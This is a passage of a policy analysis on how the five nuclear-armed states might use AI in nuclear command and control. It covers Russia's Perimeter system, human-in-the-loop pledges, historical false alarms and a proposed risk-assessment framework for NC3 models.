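Accounts of what happens before the command missiles take off are much less consistent. Timoshenko writes that Perimeter judged the situation and made decisions on its own. If its sensors confirmed a mass nuclear strike and it lost contact with the main command posts, it would launch the command missiles, and the nuclear missiles would then fire automatically. He adds that many conditions could block it. Saltini writes that the Soviets considered a fully automatic system but rejected it. The version they built could detect light, radioactivity, seismic shocks and changes in air pressure, and would then pass the authority to launch to commanders on the ground. Russian Defense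 Policy notes that others deny that Perimeter ever included such sensors. Stefanovich calls autonomous launch a theoretical possibility and says that a person always remains in the chain.

The system's recent history is also unclear. Timoshenko claims that Russia took Perimeter off duty in June 1995 at American insistence, which conflicts with Yesin's statement unless Russia later restored it. Yesin is the better witness on this point because of his former position, but he had left that position more than 20 years before the interview. Neither man says that Perimeter uses deep learning.

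The version with a human crew is more plausible than the fully automatic one, because both Stefanovich and Saltini describe it and it fits what Russian commanders say about automation. But even with a human crew, the system complicates the claim that people control the decision. The crew would act only after losing contact with the leaders, and might depend on the system's sensors to know that an attack had happened. The person who sent the order might be a junior officer in a bunker with a few instruments, carrying out a policy the president had approved earlier. Whether this counts as human control depends on whose judgement matters and how much the crew can find out for itself.

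Some also argue that Perimeter gives leaders more control. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* reports that Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, who both knew the system, told *Wired* magazine that its purpose was to restrain the Soviet leadership. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait to see whether a warning is real, instead of launching for fear of being killed within minutes. Zheleznyakov said the aim was to "cool down all these hotheads". The argument works only if the leader trusts Perimeter and accepts that a later decision may fall to a crew or a machine, and if Perimeter does not mistake some other disaster for a nuclear attack.

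Russian politicians have used this uncertainty as a threat. On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council and a former president, told Donald Trump to remember how dangerous a "dead hand" could be, "even one that doesn't exist in nature". *Medvedev reminds Trump about dangers of 'walking dead'*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, explains that the phrase refers to Perimeter. Medvedev did not confirm that the system was in service or describe how it worked. The next day, as the quarrel continued, Trump ordered nuclear submarines closer to Russia, according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025).

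## Where the five states agree on uses of AI and why they differ

For all the secrecy around Perimeter, Russian officers and engineers want AI for much the same work as specialists in the other four states. In condensed form, Saltini's table of official and expert sources shows the overlap:

| Function | United States | United Kingdom | France | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Both | Experts | Both | Both | Experts |
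| Surveillance and intelligence | Both | Both | Both | Experts | Experts |
| Decision support | Both | Both | Official | Both | Experts |
| Delivery and targeting | Both | Both | Both | Both | Experts |
| Secure communication | Both | Experts | Official | Experts | Experts |
| **Number of official entries** | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Every state has at least one kind of source for every function. Of the 25 combinations of state and function, 16 have official sources and 23 have expert sources. Saltini concludes that all five states find AI particularly valuable for surveillance, early warning, decision support and reliable communication.

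The study leaves targeting out of its list of shared uses, although it has official sources on targeting from four states, as many as for decision support and twice as many as for communication. This makes the states' common ground look safer than it is, because better targeting threatens other states' weapons in a way that better warning does not necessarily.

### How far the sources support the comparison

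Most of the official entries are about military AI in general. In Saltini's summaries, only the American entry on communication mentions both AI and NC3. All three British entries come from the Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI strategy, and four of the five French entries are based at least partly on the 2019 task-force report. For the fifth, on early warning, she cites Fayet's review, where the most direct official comment is Emmanuel Chiva's remark that other states were using such techniques. France therefore has as many official entries as the United States, although it has published almost nothing about AI in its nuclear forces.

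Some of the expert entries are also poorly sourced. Saltini's footnote for Chinese experts on early warning cites the government's 2015 defence paper, and the one for British experts on decision support cites the ministry's AI strategy. The American expert entry on communication has no footnote. These are probably mistakes, since the country reviews include plenty of expert writing on the same subjects.

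Russia's count of zero official entries depends partly on how Saltini sorted her sources. In December 2021 President Putin called for decision-support systems with AI for commanders at all levels, according to Zatsepina's *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2026), an article on AI and Russian ideas of deterrence. A year later he told the defence ministry's board to bring AI into every level of military decision-making. Saltini accepted equally general statements as official evidence for Britain and France, so by the same standard Russia should have at least one official entry.

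Zatsepina also quotes, from Shakirov's review, a 2021 text in which experts at a Russian defence ministry research centre wanted AI to analyse the political and military situation to support decisions on using strategic nuclear forces. Officials would make the final decision. This use is closer to NC3 than almost anything Saltini cites from the other four governments.

The five states may also mean different things by AI, as the broad Russian definition suggests. Workshop participants told Saltini that policy specialists were generally confused about what the term covers, and she found the same confusion in the national debates.

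The comparison is good evidence that specialists in all five states see similar uses for AI, and that their governments want it in their armed forces. The claim that the governments also agree on its usefulness in NC3 is an inference. The inference is reasonable for communication, because the same defences against cyber-attack can protect conventional and nuclear networks. It is weaker for decision support, because software that helps a brigade plan its movements has little in common with software that compares nuclear options.

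Saltini adds that experts rarely debate the use of AI in auxiliary systems, which have no direct link to command, or how that use might affect critical parts of NC3. The states may therefore agree on some supporting uses because few people have examined them closely.

### Bad data and misplaced trust

Saltini writes that the five states "would agree" that cyber-attacks and scarce, corrupted or biased data can mislead decision-makers. Her tentative wording is appropriate because she cites no joint statement. British and French officials have published such warnings, but Chinese and Russian warnings come mainly from experts.

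Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the artificial intelligence–nuclear nexus*, a SIPRI report, that some of the most persistent official warnings come from governments without nuclear weapons. In a paper for the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Stockholm Initiative, a group of states, warned that design flaws, biased data and malicious use could lead to misinterpretation and then to nuclear use. The group also worried about weapons that attack satellites. Even a reliable model could give a poor assessment if an enemy had blinded the satellite sensors that supply its data.

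A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative). If engineers set the system to raise the alarm on weaker evidence, it will miss fewer attacks but produce more false alarms. Better sensors and software can reduce both errors, but engineers still have to choose a balance for any given system. Su and colleagues argue that fear of missing a fast, stealthy strike may push states towards wider and quicker use of AI. A government that expects to lose most of its missiles in such a strike has the strongest reason to accept false alarms.

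All five states also recognise that operators may trust an AI system too much, according to Saltini. In the ELN's tabletop exercises, younger participants were noticeably more willing to trust its output. Players also seemed to trust advice more when it matched what they already believed. If real leaders behave the same way, a leader inclined to escalate would accept a model's recommendation to do so, while a cautious leader would ignore it. The software would then make leaders more confident without correcting their mistakes. The exercises are weak evidence for this, but the participants' remedy is sensible anyway. They wanted separate early-warning systems that did not all depend on the same AI data.

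### The fear of falling behind

Saltini finds that each of the five states fears a rival will be first to put advanced AI into its military systems. This can lead a government to install a system it does not trust. Suppose the government puts the probability that its rival will adopt AI at p. If the rival does so and the government does not, the government expects to suffer a loss L. Relying on an unproven system of its own adds a risk R, measured on the same scale. The government will adopt AI if

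pL > R

A government may think R is large and still adopt the system because it thinks L is larger. If L is five times R, it will adopt once it thinks its rival is more than 20 per cent likely to adopt. Its adoption then gives the rival a reason to adopt too, and both may end up with systems that neither would have chosen alone. Secrecy makes this worse because neither side can show that it is holding back, as does boasting, which raises the other side's estimate of L.

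Saltini presents this as a danger rather than an established fact. She also reports that some experts disagree and think AI is being introduced more slowly into nuclear systems than into other military systems because the algorithms are unpredictable and opaque.

There is good evidence of a fear of falling behind, especially in Russia. Zatsepina links Russian statements on AI to the Soviet ambition to "catch up and overtake" the United States, which helped justify the Soviet nuclear build-up. She reports that Russian leaders describe Western military AI as a threat and stress the need to keep pace.

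It is harder to show that this fear has changed any state's NC3. Su and colleagues cite a new export control on AI that the United States withdrew in 2025, partly because of competition with China, but they accept that the withdrawal does not necessarily affect American nuclear forces.

In December 2024 General Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said that the AI his forces were introducing for some routine operations had not yet been "fully studied and worked out". This suggests that a nuclear force may start using software before its commander fully trusts it. However, he was talking about routine work, and he gave the software's immaturity as a reason not to replace people in decisions on nuclear use.

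### Nuclear doctrine as an explanation

In her executive summary, Saltini attributes the differences between the five states to nuclear doctrine, military culture, civil-military relations and ethics. The report itself has no section on military culture but adds one on openness. She gives most space to doctrine:

| State | Doctrine as Saltini described it in 2023 | Uses of AI she thought likely |
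|---|---|---|
| United States | Deters nuclear attacks and some other strategic attacks; would use nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances to defend its own vital interests or those of allies and partners | Early warning, rapid decision support |
| Russia | Would respond to an attack with weapons of mass destruction or to conventional aggression that threatened the state's existence; may also respond to an attack on its NC3 | Early warning, comparing courses of action |
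| China | No first use: would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack | Early warning, rapid response, accurate retaliation |
| France | "Strict sufficiency": keeps only the forces it needs to threaten unacceptable damage in defence of its vital interests | Early warning, rapid decision support, resilient systems |
| United Kingdom | Minimum deterrent, with at least one missile submarine always on patrol | Early warning, decision support, secure links to submarines |

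China is the only one of the five with a no-first-use policy. The Biden administration considered and rejected one in its 2022 posture review, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research organisation.

Saltini expects early warning and fast decisions to matter with or without this policy. She reasons that China would want quick warning so it could retaliate, and the other four would want it so they had time for a limited nuclear strike. If both doctrines lead to the same uses of AI, the difference between them explains little about why the states differ on those uses.

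A better guide is whether a state plans to launch before enemy missiles land. A submarine hidden at sea can wait until explosions confirm an attack, but missiles in fixed silos may not survive that long. This would explain why France says its deterrent does not rely on an early-warning system. The United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning, and outside analysts attribute a similar posture to Russia, according to Su and colleagues. (American officials often call this "launch under attack", although the missiles would launch before any enemy warhead exploded.) By this reasoning, the United States and Russia need fast warning more than Britain and France do, although all four reserve the right to strike first.

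China's case also shows why a no-first-use promise is a poor guide. The US government claims that China may be moving towards launch on warning and cites China's new missile silos as evidence. In 2020 Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of the missile force, said that China could retaliate "before the enemy's nuclear weapons land". This would not break China's promise if the warning were correct, because the enemy would already have fired, but after a false alarm China would have started a nuclear war by mistake. Su and colleagues describe a growing Chinese network of warning satellites and radars but say that nobody has yet directly linked AI to it.

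Doctrine better explains Russia's concern with keeping its command system working. Saltini links this concern to Russia's policy that an attack on NC3 may justify a nuclear response. But any state that relies on retaliation needs its orders to get through after an attack, and France has planned for the same problem under a different doctrine.

### Changes in doctrine since 2023

In November 2024, Russia revised its nuclear doctrine to claim the right to use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear state whose aggression is backed by a nuclear-armed one. According to Su and colleagues, Russian leaders would have to consider data on missile launches, judge how critical a conventional threat was and assess the harm to important state or military infrastructure under the revised doctrine. Radar and satellites can detect a launch, but not how much support an attacker has received or whether a conventional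 threat has become critical.

The revision therefore strengthens Russia's case for AI in decision support more than its case for AI in early warning. Interpreting such a situation would probably require text-analysis software, which is among Russia's least mature military AI.

France and the United States had already linked nuclear weapons to some non-nuclear threats. France acknowledged in 2017 that incidents in cyberspace or outer space could cross the nuclear threshold. The Trump administration wrote in 2018 that it might consider a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Such policies widen the range of events that a warning system has to interpret. A missile has a visible flight path, but investigators may need days or weeks to find out who carried out a cyber-attack.

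Published doctrine is also a poor guide to what a government will do. In 2024 and 2025 Ukrainian forces used AI-guided drones on a large scale, and drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. Under the policy Saltini describes, the attacks on the radars could have been grounds for a nuclear response, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. A model that treated the doctrine as a fixed rule would have overestimated the risk of nuclear use.

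Changes in American and Chinese policy are less clear. Elbridge Colby's review may yet reduce American demand for AI in targeting. China's November 2025 white paper gives no reason to revise Saltini's expectations.

Saltini mostly treats doctrine as a cause of states' choices about AI, but AI may also change their doctrine and forces. In 2024 a report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that AI, quantum computing and better sensors could make American missile submarines easier to find. It proposed adding land-based missiles that could move by road. Su and colleagues expect some states to respond to such threats by diversifying their forces or by adopting launch on warning, which French writers also fear.

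### Different ideas of deterrence

States that want the same software can still interpret each other's behaviour differently. Zatsepina argues that Russia and the West mean different things by deterrence. In English, the word usually means threatening a response to dissuade an opponent from attacking. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back" and can include acting first to limit an opponent. Russian "strategic deterrence" continues in peace and war and combines nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, diplomacy and information operations. Russia's 2024 doctrine also calls for keeping the adversary uncertain about the "scale, time and place" of retaliation.

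In a crisis, for example, Russia might disperse its missile launchers and jam satellite signals to discourage NATO from intervening. An American model that had learned to associate those actions with preparations for an attack could rate an attack as likely. The United States might then raise the alert level of its own forces, and Russian software might classify that as confirming hostile intent. Zatsepina calls this danger inadvertent escalation, in which deliberate actions provoke a response that nobody intended. It can happen even if no sensor or computer fails.

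Zatsepina identifies a risk that Saltini's list of shared uses leaves out. Human analysts make the same mistake. She cites a debate about whether Russia counts on the United States lacking suitable low-yield nuclear weapons. Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, two specialists on the Russian military, say this Western assumption has no basis in Russian doctrine. They think Russia expects American restraint because the United States has less at stake in a distant regional war. Zatsepina's argument is still conceptual, and she makes no claim about which AI systems Russia has put into its nuclear command.

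AI would make such misunderstandings worse if it sped up decisions based on them or made them look objective. It might also help correct them. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, whom Zatsepina cites, suggest that AI could help leaders explore more scenarios and understand an adversary's motives and red lines. Zatsepina thinks this would require transparency and trust that the rivals lack. That is true of a shared system, but a government could use such a tool privately to test its own assumptions. The tool's value would depend on whether its developers included Russian ideas of deterrence and whether leaders would accept unexpected answers.

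Zatsepina cites Saltini's report as showing that the five states differ significantly in the role they allow AI to play in warning, surveillance and decision support. This claim is stronger than Saltini's evidence, which does not document what any of the states permits inside its nuclear systems.

### Openness, industry and ethics

Saltini describes the United States as the most open of the five about military and nuclear strategy, China and Russia as the most secretive, and Britain and France as somewhere in between. These differences in openness are a better explanation for what researchers can learn about each state than for what its government does.

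Saltini's discussion of civil-military relations covers how armed forces obtain technology from civilian industry. The United States and China depend on their large computer industries, but China's military-civil fusion policy connects civilian research to the armed forces much more closely. In Russia, the state directs military development and can keep paying for projects it considers critical, even though sanctions and the departure of skilled workers have hurt the commercial AI sector. This discussion does not cover Britain or France.

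Industry affects which models an armed force can obtain and how quickly, but political control of the armed forces has more influence on which ones political leaders will allow into nuclear command, as seems to be the case in China.

Saltini finds the three Western states more vocal about ethics. An advisory board to the Pentagon recommended principles for military AI in 2019, and Britain and France have taken similar steps. In January 2025, the French defence ethics committee called for "clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution" whatever an AI system does. Russian writers give ethics much less attention. Chinese officials and academics do discuss it, but Saltini could not tell how their principles apply to military decision-making.

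Published principles show the standards a government is willing to be judged by, but they are weak evidence of how its nuclear forces use AI. They can also add to a government's fear of falling behind its rivals. A government that expects its rivals to be less scrupulous, as the British government does, will also expect them to adopt risky systems early, and may lower its own standards to keep up.

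## What keeping a human in the loop commits the states to

None of the five states appears to accept complete automation of nuclear decisions, and all appear to want a person to keep the final authority. Saltini inferred this from public records, since some of the official documents do not mention nuclear weapons.

According to the VCDNP, the speakers at the Vienna panel of 21 March 2024 also agreed that the five states regard fully automated systems in NC3 as inconceivable, and that human judgement will always be part of a nuclear decision. But the speakers, Saltini, Fei Su, Fayet and Shakirov, had written most of the study, so their agreement adds little to its evidence. Interviews reported in Clingendael Spectator's *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* provide more independent support. The senior policymakers interviewed expected that people would always make launch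 decisions.

It is much less clear what the person must do. The Vienna speakers noted that states interpret "human in the loop" differently, and Saltini lists the concept among the five states' disagreements. Her evidence shows that they differ more in how precisely they describe the concept than in how they define it. She describes the United States as clear that a person makes the final decision, Britain and France as seeking a balance between technology and human judgement, China as ambiguous, and Russia as even less transparent. The less precise governments may hold the same view as the others or a very different one.

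In debates on autonomous weapons, a person "in the loop" usually has to approve an action before the machine takes it. A person "on the loop" supervises the machine, which acts unless that person stops it. Su and colleagues point out that a government promising "human control" could mean either of these or some other arrangement. The difference matters in missile warning, where a false alert is less likely to mislead a president if an officer has to confirm it before it is passed on than if it is passed on unless an officer stops it in time.

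### The 2022 and 2024 pledges

In a working paper submitted to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference and dated 29 July 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly pledged to "maintain human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". Shanahan notes that they presented this as long-standing policy and did not mention AI. The pledge therefore applies to any kind of automation, including the rule-based software already in service.

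Biden and Xi used narrower wording when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, quote them as affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, reports that a Chinese account of the meeting adds the words "instead of AI".

The 2022 pledge covers the decision and the steps before and after it. The 2024 statement covers only the decision, so China has made no joint promise that people will control the assessment of a warning. In the pledge, the three Western governments promised to maintain human control, whereas in the statement Biden and Xi agreed that it was needed. Neither text is legally binding.

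The broader wording also leaves a gap, because the three governments did not list the actions they consider "critical". Su and colleagues found that no state had fully done so by October 2025. A government could treat a model that removes noise from radar data as only a technical aid and automate that step without breaking its commitment.

The United States tried to get more states to adopt the 2022 wording. According to Shanahan, a draft of the US-led Political Declaration on military AI included almost the same sentence, but the final version of November 2023 does not mention nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that officials from states without nuclear weapons had worried in private meetings that a rule about human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

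Others doubt that the 2024 statement restrained anyone. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Biden and Xi could agree easily because neither would have considered letting AI decide. An elected leader who proposed it would face a public outcry, and an authoritarian leader is even less willing to hand such power to anyone or anything else. This is a good argument about a machine that orders a launch in normal conditions, but a weaker one about automatic retaliation after the leaders have died, when none would be left to keep the power.

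### Russia's position in late 2026

That case is most relevant to Russia, which inherited Perimeter from the Soviet Union and joined neither the 2022 pledge nor the 2024 statement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop in Washington attended by some 30 specialists and officials. They counted four of the five states as having made political statements that people should control nuclear decisions. In October 2025 Su and colleagues wrote that Russia had not yet stated a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons.

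The nearest thing to a Russian commitment is a December 2024 interview in which General Karakayev called replacing a person in the decision to use nuclear weapons "currently impractical" and said that the weapons needed "constant human attention". By saying "currently", he was judging the present technology, which could change. A commander's interview also does not bind the state.

Russian diplomats have also resisted attempts to define human control. In UN discussions of autonomous weapons, Russia argued that it was inappropriate to talk about "meaningful" control or about forms and degrees of human involvement. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, gave a more favourable account in Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта главная особенность использования Россией ИИ в военной сфере* (2026). Speaking about military AI in general, he said that Russia consistently stresses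 the human role and holds individuals and the state responsible for incidents.

A mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals seemed possible in November 2026. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that the three countries were discussing one. Putin, Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen the following week. In *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, written for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Blinova (2026) reports that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought, but her summary of the outcome does not mention AI.

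Public evidence suggests that Russia had made no equivalent commitment by late November 2026, although it had reportedly been discussing one. Blinova's summary is too brief to rule out an understanding on AI at the summit.

### A launch decision shaped by AI

Suppose a nuclear-armed state's satellites and radars pick up something unusual. One AI model discards most of the signals as noise and passes on 40 tracks. A second model puts the probability of a missile attack at 97 per cent. A third ranks three possible responses and places a strike on the enemy's remaining silos first. The leader, who has eight minutes to decide, sees the probability and the list and authorises the first option. Officers then send the order.

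Here is how that launch would fare under the commitments that four of the five states have made:

| Commitment | What people must control | Does the example satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | The weapons, politically | Yes |
| United States, Britain and France, July 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Probably not, because no person assessed the attack |
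| US posture review, October 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Probably not, for the same reason |
| US Congress, fiscal year 2025 | The execution of the President's decisions | Yes, because officers send the order |
| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |

Lin describes a similar chain, in which AI does everything from processing the sensor data to making a confident recommendation. He thinks this would technically satisfy a requirement for a human in the loop or for political control. He is right about political control and about the 2024 statement. The two texts that mention "informing" are harder to satisfy, because few pieces of information are more critical than a judgement that missiles are on their way. But Lin also notes that it is unclear whether "the loop" includes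 the assessment of early warning, and a government could use that uncertainty to defend the arrangement.

A state could involve a human at every stage by requiring an officer to press a button within 30 seconds to confirm each model's output. The launch would then arguably satisfy all five commitments. But the officer would have no time to examine the discarded signals, so the leader would know hardly more than without this step.

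The leader in the example can still refuse to launch, wait for explosions to confirm the attack, choose the third option or ask whether another source agrees. No model can overrule a refusal. But the leader needs a reason to refuse, and all the information on the screen supports launching. The leader cannot see the signals that the first model removed or consider a response that the third model left off its list. In discussions of autonomous weapons, states have said that operators need the ability to interrupt a system and enough information about it and its surroundings. The leader here can interrupt the process but lacks that information.

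Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", because they at least make governments ask what people should do. He also offers more practical tests. An application of AI is less risky if people have time to review its output, can compare the output with a known truth, and can keep working competently when the AI fails. The first model in the example might pass the second test, because engineers can check how well it recognises a rocket plume. The third model would fail it, because nobody can establish in advance the correct response to a nuclear attack.

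A government might fail to keep AI out of this chain even if it wanted to. Shanahan warns that AI in conventional surveillance and intelligence systems could shape nuclear decisions without the leader knowing. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on troop movements, and the summary might then reach the President in an ordinary briefing. Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. Without such a rule, a government cannot be sure it is keeping a promise about "informing" a decision.

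Participants in the Washington workshop knew of no American guidance or measures for deciding where AI may be used in NC3. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said the same about the Pentagon in a Politico story reported by Futurism, which also quotes a senior official as supporting "the need to maintain human control over nuclear weapons". The workshop report recommends turning that principle into technical requirements, training and doctrine. How to do so was still under discussion in November 2026, when Arms Control Today published the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command*, a feature on putting human control into practice.

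### The tabletop exercises

Experiments can partly show how people behave with such software. Saltini drew five observations from the ELN's two tabletop exercises on AI in a nuclear crisis.

She noticed first that AI added to the flow of data and could overwhelm decision-makers. She links this to the players' preference for traditional systems, and suggests that leaders in a crisis may also fall back on simpler information. Falling back in this way is a form of human control, but it works only if the older systems still function and people still know how to use them. Participants in the Washington workshop worried that these skills would decay as people came to rely on machines.

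Second, she observed that the players trusted advice more when it matched their beliefs, which is known as confirmation bias. In the launch example, this bias could lead someone who thought war unlikely to dismiss a correct warning.

The third was automation bias, which Saltini noticed mainly among younger participants. She thinks familiarity with technology may explain it. If she is right, the bias could vary along the chain of command, because the officers who check warnings are usually younger than the leaders who receive them. But at the Washington workshop, some people expected older leaders to distrust AI, while others said that leaders are often more accepting of it than the staff below them.

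Players also wanted strong human supervision and an understanding of the logic behind the AI's output. Saltini adds that people often can't tell whether an AI-enhanced system was reliable until the crisis is over. An explanation would help most if it gave an officer something to check during the crisis, such as the two radar tracks a warning depended on. Without that, a fluent explanation might just increase misplaced trust.

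Finally, participants wanted independent early-warning systems. This is the most useful of the five observations for interpreting the pledges, because it concerns what the person in the loop can find out. An officer can discover that one source is wrong by checking it against a second, independent source, but not by looking at the same data on another screen.

The exercises show that specialists sometimes react in these ways, which is enough to justify a proper experiment. Saltini published no numbers for them, so they cannot show how common the reactions are or what causes them.

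The finding about age shows why the number of players matters. If four of five younger players and two of five older ones trusted the AI, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if age had no effect, at least four of the six who trusted it would fall in the younger group about 26 per cent of the time. A better experiment would have more players and give some of them the same advice from a human analyst, to separate trust in AI from trust in advice generally.

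The five observations also concern how players used AI themselves. The exercises were designed to explore whether believing that an adversary had AI in its NC3 made players escalate, but Saltini does not report whether it did.

### When the person has the wrong information

The website Russia Matters has a summary of the ELN report under Saltini's name. The summary ends with seven remarks that are not in her report, including the claim that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The remarks come almost word for word from *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on russianforces.org, and Russia Matters probably merged two summaries by mistake. The post has no byline, but Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, runs the site and almost certainly wrote it. He had already given a talk on the subject, *Nuclear command and control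 and AI* (Podvig, 2019).

Podvig based his argument on two American false alarms, which he reconstructed from declassified documents and a report to the Senate. In 1980 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) received data from every warning sensor. Three other command centres, including the one that controlled the bombers, received NORAD's analysis and direct data from only some of the sensors. Their duty officers could compare the analysis with the data they received directly.

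At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at the bombers' headquarters showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. About two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller sent crews to their aircraft and told them to start their engines. NORAD gave the all-clear a minute later, but the displays then showed more missiles, at one point 2,020. At 2.40 NORAD judged the information false. Nine minutes later, the duty officer at the Pentagon still called a higher-level conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

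The cause was a 47-cent computer chip that randomly put the digit 2 into messages NORAD sent continuously to check that the circuits worked. When the fault recurred on 6 June, the bombers' headquarters sent its crews out again, although NORAD had warned users after the first alarm.

Podvig concluded that the officers gave too much weight to a display that their own sensors contradicted. They were following checklists written on the assumption that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute, and the same assumption affected their judgement. He thinks AI could make this worse. In 1980 an officer could telephone NORAD, which knew what its sensors had detected. If an AI model had produced the display and NORAD did not know how, the call might not resolve the contradiction.

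He also accepts that keeping people in the loop is vital, and his own example supports this more strongly than he suggests. The bombers stayed on the ground, and the alarm never escalated to the conference that included the President. If the display had been connected directly to a launch order, a faulty chip could have started a nuclear war. The officers responded slowly and somewhat irrationally, but they had several chances to notice that the numbers made no sense, and on one of those occasions they did.

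People are most useful when they know something that the warning system does not. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then reported an attack. Lin argues that an AI model combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack. To catch the error, someone had to look outside the data. Petrov did the same in 1983, when unusual sunlight through clouds caused the Soviet system to report missiles. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), his superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol. A government can keep its promise of a human in the loop and still train its officers never to depart from protocol as Petrov did.

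Saltini and Pan offer a way to compare these effects. They borrow the event tree from civil nuclear safety, where engineers start with a fault and work out the chance that each safeguard fails to catch it. Suppose that a warning system produces f false reports a year, that other equipment misses a share s of them, and that people miss a share h of those that remain. The expected number of accidental escalations a year is

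f × s × h

NORAD told Senate investigators that its equipment transmitted false information two or three times a year, so f could be 2. The other values are invented. If equipment fails to catch one false report in 100 and nobody checks the ones it misses, the formula gives one accident every 50 years. If people check those reports but see only the AI's output and miss half of the errors, it gives one every 100 years. If they have independent information and miss only one in 100, it gives one every 5,000 years.

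On these numbers, even a poor human check halves the risk, while a well-informed one reduces it a hundredfold. The states' pledges don't distinguish between the two. Saltini and Pan conclude that a promise to keep people in the loop, without a limit on the overall risk, provides "little more than an illusion of safety". That criticism is fair if governments treat the promise as sufficient, but it understates how much safer even a poor check is than none.

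Keeping a human in the loop also assumes that people want to avoid a nuclear war. The Clingendael Spectator article warns that policymakers tend to value human judgement uncritically, as if everyone were risk-averse and would reason alike in a crisis. Zatsepina also questions whether we can rely on human rationality for restraint. A leader already inclined to strike may accept a doubtful warning that Petrov would have rejected, and that would still count as human control under the pledges.

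## The proposed risk assessment and moratorium

In her main report, Saltini proposed that the five states assess the risk of each AI model in each use within NC3, and stop adding the riskiest models in the meantime. The assessment would give governments a way to decide which models to allow, a decision they can leave open even when they promise human control over nuclear weapons. She offered the assessment as an initial concept and left the states to develop it into a scoring system.

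### How the framework measures risk

The framework divides risk into technological risk, which depends on the model itself, and integration risk, which depends on where the armed forces use the model and how closely people supervise it.

Saltini divides technological risk into five parts:

- Transparency: how well people can understand the way the model reaches its output.
- Generalisability: how well the model adapts to different tasks, subjects and methods.
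- Performance: how well it does its tasks, as measured by standard tests.
- Scalability: how much it improves with more data, computing power and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).
- Reliability: how often it gives confident but false outputs, how easily attackers can manipulate it, and how well its behaviour matches what people want, which researchers call alignment.

Saltini counts good performance as a source of risk, arguing that the most capable and versatile models also tend to be opaque and that growth in scale and ability brings new risks. This argument fits large language models reasonably well but a narrow detector badly. Halving a detector's errors improves its performance and should lower its risk. To work, the framework would have to separate accuracy at the assigned task, which lowers risk, from breadth of ability, which can raise it.

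For integration risk, she sorts uses into four tiers:

| Impact | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring the health of systems, choosing communication paths, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics |
| High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, identifying preparations for a launch, identifying targets |
| Very high | Autonomous retaliation |

She then adds three levels of autonomy. Light automation covers a single task. A semi-autonomous system does part of the work but leaves crucial decisions to people. A fully autonomous system decides and acts without them. The tiers and levels overlap because autonomous retaliation is fully autonomous by definition.

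Saltini had deep learning in mind but wanted the framework to apply to later kinds of AI with similar risks. She presented it as consistent with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Lin notes the Trump administration has since revoked.

### Three systems assessed

A small neural network that routes messages between command posts would be a clear case of low risk under the framework. It does one narrow job, and engineers can measure how many messages arrive and how quickly. Saltini puts this use in the lowest tier and thinks opacity matters less here than in strategic decisions.

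The answer is less clear if the network works without supervision, as it would have to if it rerouted traffic within milliseconds. It would then combine the lowest impact with the highest autonomy, and the framework has no rule for weighing the two together. An attacker who tampered with the network might also send a launch order down a jammed link. The harm would depend on whether the order could travel by another route, but the 2023 framework does not include backups as a factor.

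A vision model that reads satellite images is harder to assign to a risk tier. Saltini writes that such a model would carry high risk if it were opaque and prone to false outputs. She puts analysing sensor data in the moderate tier and identifying launch preparations in the high tier, but a single model could do both with the same image. Counting the vehicles at a missile base is analysing sensor data. Reporting that three launchers have left their shelters may be identifying launch preparations, and passing on their coordinates is identifying targets. The tier depends on how people use the output, which can change in a crisis without any change to the software.

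The framework also sets no acceptable error rate. Suppose the model checks 10,000 images a day and wrongly detects launch preparations in one of every 1,000. In peacetime, analysts could check the ten false reports a day by eye. At the same error rate, ten false reports sent straight to a president's advisers during a crisis could be disastrous.

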